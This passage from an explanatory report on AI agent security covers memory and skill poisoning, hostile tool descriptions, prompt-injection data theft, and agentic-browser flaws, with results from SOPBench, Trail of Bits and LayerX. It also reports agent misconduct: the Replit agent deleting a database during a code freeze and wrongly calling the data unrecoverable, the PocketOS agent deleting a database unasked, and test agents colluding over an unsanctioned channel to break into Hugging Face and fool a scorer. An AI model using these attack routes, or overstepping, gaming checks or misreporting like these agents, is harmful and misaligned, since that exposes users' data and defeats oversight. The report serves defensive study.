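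Some experimental coding agents rewrite their own software as well as their notes. In a September 2026 paper listed in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno showed that a poisoned benchmark could make several such research systems evolve a tendency to write vulnerable code, even on unrelated tasks. This resembles training-data poisoning because the agent learns from corrupted tests, but the change need not be in the model's weights.

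### Hostile tools and add-on skills

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data sources, each provider runs a server that supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for every tool. The agent's software passes this text to the model, which needs it to use the tools, but a user may see little more than a tool's name.

The provider writes the tool's description, so a dishonest provider can include instructions in it. Unlike an honest tool that an agent uses badly, a tool with a hostile description can affect an agent that never calls it, because the description may already be in the agent's context window while it uses other tools. A currency converter's description could therefore influence what the expenses assistant does with the worker's email.

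Chu describes a malicious MCP server that looks legitimate to an agent and uses hidden instructions in its tool descriptions to steal data. Chu calls this a production incident but explains what such a server can do without giving a date or a victim, so the account is better evidence of a weakness than of actual harm.

A tool can also become malicious after a user has approved it. The agent's software may fetch the tool's description again each time it connects to the server, and the provider, a new owner or an intruder who has taken over the server can change the text between connections. If the software doesn't compare the new description with the approved one, the user may never know that it has changed. Even that comparison won't reveal a change to the program behind the tool, which can start copying data elsewhere while the description stays the same.

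Skills carry a similar risk. A skill is written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a certain type of task. People share skills through public marketplaces. Gadgil and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the security company Snyk about malicious skills on one such marketplace, ClawHub. These skills altered the files in which agents keep their memories and rules of behaviour. The changes were meant to last, since removing a skill doesn't necessarily undo what it has written elsewhere.

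According to Gadgil and colleagues, researchers at Cisco showed that a malicious package from a public code library could alter Claude Code's memory for all of a user's projects, and that the change survived a restart. Anthropic then blocked that particular method. Another study they cite found that a skill's text can influence whether people or agents find and choose it, and how a marketplace judges it. If a marketplace uses a language model to screen new skills, a skill's author may therefore be able to write text that sways the model's decision.

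Users can also poison their own agents by accident. Programmers often publish the instruction files they use with coding agents, and others copy them. Someone who pastes in a long file adopts every rule in it, including any they haven't read.

### How this differs from injection

A planted document can lead an agent to repeat a false claim without giving it any instructions, as with the hotel's false price. The passages in *PoisonedRAG* only stated false answers, and Zou and colleagues argued that this made them less conspicuous than injected instructions. Poisoned documents can contain instructions too, in which case the attack is also an injection, as EchoLeak was.

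Memory mainly changes the timing of an attack. Gadgil and colleagues compare the difference to that between reflected and stored cross-site scripting, in which a website delivers an attacker's code to a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, the code arrives with a particular request and affects only that visit. In the stored form, the site keeps the code and also delivers it to later visitors. A hostile note resembles the stored form, so an investigator who examines only the session in which the harm occurs could miss the cause. The note may also have more influence than the email did. Das and colleagues point out that software often places memories among the system's standing instructions, which models learn to trust more than tool results.

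The number of victims depends on how many people share the poisoned source. A poisoned note in one person's assistant affects that person and anyone the assistant deals with on their behalf. A false page in a company wiki can mislead every employee who asks about the subject, and a poisoned description of a popular tool reaches everyone who uses it. When several people share an agent's memory, one of them may be the attacker. Chu cites an experiment called MINJA, in which an attacker using only ordinary queries succeeded in planting records in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time. Das and colleagues consider a malicious user less realistic than a malicious email. That seems right for a personal assistant, but less so for a customer service agent that learns from everyone who contacts it.

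After the Lisbon conference, the expenses assistant saved a note that the hotel sends its invoices by web link. If the email behind that note came from an impostor, the note might also contain the impostor's web address and bank details. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss these false facts. When the worker returned to the hotel in June, the assistant could pay the wrong account without reading another hostile message. A saved note could also contain an instruction, such as to copy future claims to an outside address, which might do no harm until a claim included a passport scan. If the employer pooled the notes from every employee's trips, one false entry could misdirect payments across the company. The entry would be much easier to correct if each note recorded which email it came from.

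## Unsafe sequences of tool and API calls

An agent can do harm even when its model, documents and notes are all sound, because actions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Many of an agent's tools work through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request a service from another. Suppose an agent is allowed to read its user's private files and to post on a public forum. If it reads a file and then posts the contents, it leaks the file without making any call the user had forbidden.

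### Why checking each call misses the problem

The expenses assistant's employer might install software that checks every tool call before it runs. The worker keeps a passport scan in a travel folder that the assistant is allowed to read, so the software approves a call to read the scan. The assistant is also allowed to email hotels about bills, so the software approves a message to the hotel in Lisbon. If the message includes the scan, a stranger at the hotel receives the worker's passport details, even though both calls followed the rules.

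A stricter rule could block any email with a passport attached. But some hotels need passport details to register a guest, and the worker might ask the assistant to send them. To tell the two cases apart, the software needs a record of what the worker asked for and which files the assistant has already opened, and the call to send an email includes neither.

In symbols, for a sequence of calls *a*₁ to *aₙ*:

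*C*(*a*₁) = *C*(*a*₂) = … = *C*(*aₙ*) = 1 does not imply *S*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₙ*) = 1

where *C* equals 1 if the rules permit a call, and *S* equals 1 if the result of the whole sequence is acceptable. The order matters too. An agent that posts a message and then reads the private file has made the same types of call and leaked nothing. Chu describes such harm as emergent, because it comes from the combination of authorised actions and not from any one of them.

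Nobody can test every sequence of tool calls an agent could make. Even ignoring the details of each call, an agent with 10 tools has 100 possible ordered pairs of calls and 1,000 sequences of three. With 20 tools, it has 400 pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST, predicts that the risk of accidental failures will grow as developers add tools, partly because more chains of actions become possible. Most of those chains are harmless, and one rule can cover many of the others, but testing each tool separately reveals little about what an agent could do with all of them.

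Some unsafe sequences of calls involve no private data. If the employer requires a manager's approval for payments above €1,000, two payments of €900 to the same hotel would avoid the requirement. Li and colleagues also warn that software recovering from a failure may repeat an action. If the payments service is slow to confirm a transfer, the assistant might pay the bill again, and the hotel would receive twice what it was owed even though each payment looked correct.

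### The confused deputy

David C calls a language model a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A user could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory.

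Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging information to that file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there, though the user couldn't have done so directly.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler should have used Tymshare's permission only for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging information, but it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a way to switch between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. The last version of the rules Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

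An expenses assistant gets some of its authority from the worker, who lets it read their mailbox, and some from the employer, who lets it make payments. If an impostor's email leads it to pay a new account, the payments service receives a valid request from a program with permission to pay, so the impostor doesn't need access to that service.

The compiler did exactly what its code specified, and an engineer could work out which permission it should have used for each file. But a language model may also mistake a stranger's text for the worker's request. Letting the assistant specify whose authority it is using therefore wouldn't be enough, because it could name the wrong person.

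Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory. An agent can become unsafe in the same way, without any change to its model or existing tools. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and drafts replies for the worker may be reasonably safe until someone lets it send those replies.

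The problem can also spread across several agents. Li and colleagues describe an attacker manipulating one agent into instructing a second agent that has more access. The second agent may then do something that neither the user nor the first agent intended. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that the service at the end of such a chain may receive only the last agent's name, with no record of the person whose request started it.

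### Instagram accounts that a support assistant gave away

In 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The assistant, introduced in March, could link a new email address to an account and reset its password. Attackers asked it to link their own addresses to accounts they didn't own. SecurityWeek calls the flaw a classic confused deputy issue, since the assistant had access to Meta's account management systems that the attackers lacked.

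Linking an address and resetting a password are normal steps in helping someone who has lost access to an account, but if the person asking is not the owner, these steps can give the account to a thief. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, others advertised stolen account names for sale. A Meta spokesperson said on the Monday that the company had fixed the problem. On the Tuesday, however, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the attackers' chat groups claimed that the method still worked.

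This attack had real victims, unlike the EchoLeak demonstration. The attackers typed their requests to the assistant themselves, so it was not an indirect prompt injection, and a filter for hostile web pages or emails would not have caught it. If Meta's account systems had required proof of ownership before changing an address, the assistant's mistake would probably have done no harm.

### The lethal trifecta

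Some dangerous combinations of capabilities are easy to recognise in advance. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data.

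According to the trifecta idea, an outsider's text can't make an agent leak its user's data if any one of the three elements is missing. An agent that reads hostile web pages and can send messages, but has no private data, has nothing to leak. A developer can apply this idea without estimating how often a model will resist an attack. It also fits how companies have repaired their products. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, and reports that the companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route data could leave by.

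Users who connect their own tools don't get that protection. The Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from different providers, and no provider knows what the others' tools can do. One tool may be enough to create the risk, since an email account contains private data, receives messages from strangers and can send messages out.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, researchers showed in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through messages to the user's own inbox. Copilot could send these messages without approval, presumably because they seemed harmless, but when the user opened one, the way their software displayed it could send data to an attacker. In July, a researcher got past restrictions on which web addresses Anthropic's Claude could visit and extracted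 a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

The trifecta doesn't measure how likely a theft is. The expenses assistant has all three capabilities, and so do most assistants that are useful for office work. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, yet applying the trifecta to two assistants built on those models would give the same result if they had the same tools.

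The trifecta also covers only theft of data. An agent that reads a hostile email and can delete files can destroy the user's work even if it has no way to send data out. A fraudulent payment may reveal nothing private to the attacker. The trifecta also doesn't apply when an agent deletes a database by mistake, with no attacker involved, and Willison doesn't suggest that it does. In August 2026, he described accidental damage and prompt injection as two separate safety problems, and was more worried about injection.

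### A public comment that exposed private projects

The GitHub case of May 2025 had all three elements of the trifecta. GitHub stores programmers' code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by filing an "issue". GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues, open repositories and propose changes to code.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the attack on a test account with several private repositories and one public one, which contained a simple game. The researchers filed an issue containing hostile instructions on the public repository. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, to look at the open issues. Claude read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and put information from them into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it.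 The information included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as intended, and the agent had permission to read the user's private repositories and propose changes to public ones. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. The company calls this kind of attack a "toxic agent flow", meaning an indirect prompt injection that triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls.

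Invariant Labs sells software to detect such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise them. It demonstrated this one on its own account and doesn't report any real victims. But it published the agent's full record of tool calls, and the attack used only ordinary features of GitHub. One of its proposed rules would limit an agent to a single repository per session. Because that rule compares each call with earlier ones, it could stop this leak where checking each call separately would not. It would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another when a programmer asks it to.

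In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as passwords and access tokens. This blocks a common way of stealing them. However, the scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the demonstration, because neither looks like a credential.

### Databases deleted without an attacker

In July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a live database although nobody had attacked it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change the software. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

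The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context window. According to SaaStr's account, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The application also used a single database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A command to clear a database can be reasonable while a programmer is testing an application, but in this case it destroyed real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but he restored it manually. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also said it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates any other answer, and this agent had just been wrong about the backup. There is better evidence that development and production shared a database, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an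 agent in development had deleted production data. Masad called this unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the development and production databases automatically.

The loss was smaller than some headlines suggested. According to heise online's report on the incident, *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demonstration, although the data was real. Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

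A similar accident in April 2026 affected PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports Crane's account that the agent ran into a credentials problem and deleted the database to fix it, without asking for confirmation. Rental companies lost access to bookings and customer records during an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe.

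According to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, on the user's computer and used it to request the deletion. Railway's API carried out the request immediately. A coding agent normally has to read files on its user's computer, the token was valid, and its holder was entitled to delete databases. No step broke a rule that Railway's software enforced, but together the steps shut down a business over a weekend.

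The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Crane at first thought the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, they only appeared unavailable, and Railway keeps further copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Crane confirmed two days after the incident that the data was back.

In September 2026, Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to a technical misunderstanding. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a command meant to empty the outer folder can also delete the contents of the linked one. In October, an agent reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television programme. According to TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere*, this destroyed "hundreds of days" of production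 work and delayed the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that somebody had given the agent access to the production server.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, and a list of accidents can't show how often they happen without a count of the tasks agents completed safely. Still, the number of cases suggests that the Replit deletion was not an isolated event.

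### Agents that broke into another organisation's systems

Agents have also damaged systems that didn't belong to their users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and that agents worked together for days to find ways to make the scoring system accept false solutions.

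No outsider had directed the agents, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have stopped them. They were pursuing a good score in a way that defeated the purpose of the test, which is an example of specification gaming. The break-in would probably count as a control incident under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026.

Because a test of hacking skill is an unusual setting, this case is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would break into anything. Milder overreach is more common. METR (2026) found in its June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking extreme action to gain long-term power. The worker is more likely to face an expenses assistant that can't find a receipt and tries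 every folder and password it can reach.

### How small errors become large losses

A mistaken call does more damage when the agent's credentials allow more than its task requires. The token in the PocketOS case gave access to everything in the user's Railway account, the widest access Railway offered. Railway also offered tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's software didn't make the choice clear. The OpenID Foundation reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents. Its members had seen private equity firms give AI assistants the partners' credentials for work on mergers, and insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human staff. Nobody can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted.

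Credentials can also last too long. The foundation's members found companies storing agent tokens that stayed valid for four months, whereas the foundation recommends that tokens for most tasks expire within minutes. These are anonymous reports from identity specialists, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

When an agent acts quickly, people have less chance to intervene. Li and colleagues note that the security of desktop computers partly depends on people acting slowly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Crane was watching the agent but could do nothing, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. In the September case, files were deleted at a rate of about 466 a second, based on the figures in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

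An agent that works quickly has more opportunities to make mistakes. The OpenID Foundation says that agents may make thousands of API calls an hour. If each call had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and the errors were independent, an agent making 1,000 calls would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of making at least one serious error. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent may keep acting on the same misunderstanding. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves an incorrect fact to memory and uses it in later decisions.

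Whether a loss is permanent depends partly on how the agent made the change. Someone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway didn't add the same delay to its API until after the PocketOS incident. Agents tend to use the API, so the delay had mostly protected people, who are slower and probably more careful. The data was recovered in both the Replit and PocketOS incidents because Replit and PocketOS's hosting company had backups.

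Users could in principle catch a dangerous call if they had to approve each one, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automatic alternative, and people may take less care in a paid test than with their own files. Even so, the failure rate is very high for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous.

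A harmful sequence may be harder to notice than a single dangerous command. By default, Claude Desktop would have asked the user to confirm each tool call in the GitHub demonstration, although Invariant Labs says many users allow them all. Requests to open a private repository and to propose a change both look normal when a programmer is working on code. To stop the leak, the user would have had to read the text of the proposed change and notice a salary in it.

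## Browser agents that act with the user's logins

Most agents can reach only the services someone has connected to them, but a browser agent operates web pages in its user's browser and can reach any site the user can open. The expenses assistant uses the worker's browser to reach the employer's portal. If the worker's bank and private email are also open in that browser, the assistant may be able to reach them, even though they are unrelated to the hotel bill.

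Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. The policy restricts the programs inside web pages. A browser agent isn't one of those programs, so it can carry information between sites in ways that a web page can't.

### Cookies and the same-origin policy

When the worker logs in to the portal, the portal's server sends the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the session. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the portal, so the worker doesn't have to type a password on every page. Until the session ends, the server accepts requests with that cookie as the worker's own. It usually can't distinguish requests made by the worker from requests an agent makes through the same browser.

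Most web pages also contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Without the same-origin policy, a script on a hostile page could load the worker's bank site in the background, with the bank's cookie attached, and read the balance. The policy also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many news sites do with adverts. The advert's scripts can't read the article's page if the two come from different origins.

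Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page *w* as

*o*(*w*) = (scheme, host, port)

where the scheme is usually http or https, the host is the site's name, and the port is a number that directs traffic within a server. A script on page *a* may read data from page *b* only if

*o*(*a*) = *o*(*b*)

or if *b*'s site has explicitly allowed it. All three parts must match, so even the http and https versions of one site are different origins.

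The policy doesn't apply to people, so the worker can read an amount on the hotel's page and type it into the portal. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a violation, because the person who moves the data also authorised the move.

### How an agent carries data between sites

A browser agent moves data much as the worker does, but automatically. It reads the hotel's page into its context window, goes to the portal and types the amount into a form. The browser doesn't block this because no script on either page has accessed the other page.

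In this case, the worker wanted the assistant to move the data, but it could also move data the other way without the worker wanting it to. Suppose the assistant has just read the worker's salary on the portal, and the hotel's page contains an injected instruction to enter it in a contact form. If the assistant follows the instruction, the hotel's site could receive salary information that a script on its page could not have obtained.

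Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that the same-origin policy in an agentic browser is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. This makes the protection much weaker, because the browser's own check compares three values and gives the same answer every time, whereas every model in the Gray Swan competition followed some injected instructions.

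An agent can act on other sites as well as read them. In an older attack called cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, with the user's cookie attached. Websites commonly defend against this by including in each genuine form a secret value that the hostile page can't read. If an attacker directs an agent to open and submit the genuine form, the agent sends the secret value too, so this defence doesn't help.

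### Seven browsers tested in early 2026

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026 to see what each browser would still prevent if an injection succeeded.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages about an invented person called Alice, each naming different animals that she liked. For example, one page mentioned cats and embedded a page from another origin that mentioned horses. If an agent answering a question about the first page said that Alice liked horses, it had read the embedded page. They recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and as absent only after repeating failed attempts at least three times. An agent with a "no" for a behaviour may therefore still have been capable of it.

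These are the results that matter most for moving data between sites:

| Product | Read an embedded page from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
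| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

All seven could see pages as the logged-in user saw them, but in agent mode Atlas could do so only after the user had switched on its logged-in setting. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

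In the test shown in the last column, the user told the agent to do whatever the page said, and the page openly asked it to fill in two boxes, so this was not a test of realistic attacks. Atlas complied. The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet declined, and one explained that it couldn't follow instructions embedded in web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that a more sophisticated attempt might have worked.

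#### The demonstration on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete data theft on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary of a hostile page that embedded a page from another origin. Atlas read both pages, followed the hostile page's instructions, and sent text from the embedded page to the attacker. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script from doing this.

The theft also worked in the opposite direction, with a hostile embedded page taking text from the page around it. This version is more worrying because ordinary sites routinely embed content from strangers. The University of Washington compares it to an advert on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

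Such an attack works only if the injection succeeds and the agent can both read content from the two origins and send text somewhere the attacker can read it. When the hostile page is the outer one, the sensitive site must also let other sites embed it and let its login cookie work inside the frame. Modern sites often block one or the other, so embedded pages from other origins rarely contain secrets. An attack by an embedded advert needs neither permission, because the private information is already on the outer page.

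Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the technical conditions, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who hadn't set out to develop sophisticated injections, didn't find one that worked on them. Their evidence therefore shows that these three products relied on the model to refuse injected instructions, but not how often it would do so.

#### Forged actions and mixed memories

Claude for Chrome worried them for another reason. The other products are built into their makers' browsers, but Claude for Chrome is an extension, an add-on that a user installs, with permission to access every site. It was the only product that would run new scripts in a page, including in an embedded page from another origin. In one demonstration, it changed an outer page after reading instructions in an embedded one. The user had to confirm this first, so the demonstration shows what the agent could do after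 accepting an instruction, but does not establish that a stranger could make it accept one.

Chat history can mix information from different sites without any injection. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, using pages from past conversations. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also shared history between tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a fake bank page with a false phone number. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent at the time, but give the false number when the user later asks for the bank's, because the number is no longer linked to its source. This is a form of memory poisoning that only requires the attacker to get the user to visit a page.

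#### Stricter designs and what they cost

Firefox had the most restrictive design. Its model received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and the user could see exactly what Firefox had sent. The text left out embedded pages. Copilot in Edge also did not seem to detect embedded pages, but it was the only product that read tabs from other origins without permission or the help of chat history.

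None of the stricter products could fill in a form. The worker could use Firefox AI Mode to summarise the hotel's cancellation policy but not to file the claim. Roesner and Kohlbrenner see this trade-off as the central problem and don't think anyone has solved it.

A browser's strict result can also change. In early trials, Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included embedded text in its summaries, but it consistently failed to detect such text in the official experiments. This suggests that training or instructions kept the model from using the text, and a developer can change either without altering the browser's structure.

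#### The makers' replies

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings, and Roesner described good exchanges with all three. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The Atlas demonstration did use a simplified injection, but the research was about what the browser allows after an injection succeeds, and a more sophisticated injection would have shown the same thing.

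According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when it came out, but the University of Washington's announcement says that Perplexity declined the report. Microsoft, whose products the researchers also tested, had supported the work with gifts.

The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the milder advice to proceed with caution. They warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can insert scripts into pages.

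### SOPBench

Roesner and Kohlbrenner established what the products could do, but not how often an attack would succeed. Wang and colleagues measured this with SOPBench, a benchmark published in June 2026. They imitated ten kinds of private page, including a bank, an email account, a pharmacy and a staff portal, and five public sites where an attacker might post something: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. This gave 50 pairings of a private page with a public one.

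In the main tests, the user first gave the agent a task on the private page, then a different one on the public page, where the attacker had planted an instruction. The private information was still in the agent's interaction history. Wang and colleagues counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted onto the public page.

The researchers tested Atlas and Comet by hand, three times for each pairing. Across all pairings, Atlas leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs provide little evidence about any one pairing, but the totals are high for every model.

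The SOPBench figures are also far above the 3.2% average in the Gray Swan competition, probably partly because researchers wrote the SOPBench attacks to suit each page, while the competition's average includes all failed attempts, even those by beginners. SOPBench also didn't require the agent to hide the leak from its user. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues tested complete products, including any protections the makers had added.

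Leaks were far more common when the attacker controlled the whole page. Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS, an open-source browser, 100 times per pairing. With GPT-5.4 as its model and an instruction written by hand, it leaked information onto the imitation Reddit pages in an average of 20% of runs. On the Google Forms pages, it leaked in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page and in 81% of runs for the tenth. An attacker on Reddit controls only a post or comment, whereas the owner of a form controls the whole page. Models may also be more likely to type personal details into a form because that is more normal than posting them in a discussion.

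When another model rewrote the hostile text over repeated trials, the average attack success rate on the Reddit pages also rose, from 20% to 54%. Wang and colleagues didn't try this on Atlas or Comet, so a determined attacker may succeed more than 66% of the time.

SOPBench also includes tests with no attacker. In these, a public page embedded a private one, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a box. The private information reached the public page in every run. This result is less alarming than it looks because the private page had to allow embedding, which real sites with private information often block, and the user had asked for a summary of everything on the screen. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when BrowserOS visited the two pages one after the other with no injection.

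### Four trust zones

SOPBench covers one kind of harm, the movement of private data from one site to another. The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and found a wider range. In Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, its researchers divide the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- The chat context contains the conversation and whatever else the agent is working with.
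- Third-party servers run the language model, so anything in the chat context may leave the user's computer.
- Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is everything else on the internet, including attackers' sites.

Problems arise when information crosses between zones without enough control. Trail of Bits names four kinds of crossing. Outside text can enter the chat, which is how injection begins. Private data from the user's sites can also enter the chat. Information from the chat can change something on the user's sites or in the browser. Information can also leave the chat for the outside world.

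The harm depends on which crossings an attacker can combine. Injection alone can make an agent give false answers. Trail of Bits used it to make one name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. If information can also leave the chat, the attacker can steal the conversation. If the agent can read the user's logged-in sites as well, the attacker can steal data from those sites. These three ingredients make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

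The trifecta does not cover attacks that pass from the chat back into the user's sites. In one demonstration, a hostile page made the agent silently log the user in to the attacker's account. The agent leaked nothing, but users who thought the account was their own might have typed private information into it. In another, the agent could fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites.

Trail of Bits also showed that data theft can happen entirely within one site. Its researchers sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and leaked them. The same-origin policy cannot block this route, even in principle, because the attacker's message and the user's private messages have the same origin and the stolen data could leave through the Instagram chat.

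Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because the companies declined to coordinate disclosure. Outsiders can't tell which ones had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them. It also found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the open-source software that Chrome and many other browsers share. An injection that sends an out-of-date browser to a hostile site could also let that site attack the browser through security flaws that newer versions have fixed.

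### Attacks on Comet, Atlas and Claude

Other researchers have published attacks on named products. In August 2025, the security team at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that hostile text in a Reddit post could misdirect Perplexity's Comet browser when a user asked it to summarize the discussion. According to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, Comet could open the user's Gmail in another tab, extract their email address and start a password recovery. Brave found that Perplexity's attempted fix didn't remove the vulnerability. In March 2026, the security company Zenity reported an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation, which an outsider can send to anyone whose email address they know.

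*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test in which the security company LayerX targeted six browsers and plugins, including Atlas, Comet and Claude's extension. A hostile page, presented as a game, persuaded the agents that normal rules didn't apply. All six then copied a harmless file, standing in for login credentials, from the user's GitHub account and sent it to the attacker. None flagged this as a breach of its rules.

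In June 2026, LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic had attempted a fix that failed, and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. It said three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, hadn't responded. A fix for one deceptive game may do little to stop another, since the attack relied on persuasion and not on a fault in the browser's code.

### When another extension commands the agent

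In all these attacks, hostile text had to mislead a model. Three findings from 2026 show that an attacker may be able to skip that step. If another program in the browser can send the agent commands, the agent's resistance to injection doesn't protect it, because the commands appear to come from the user.

LayerX found the first of these flaws, ClaudeBleed, in late April. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, but LayerX found that it checked only which site a command came from, not which program had sent it. Another browser extension could therefore run a script on claude.ai and have Claude act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

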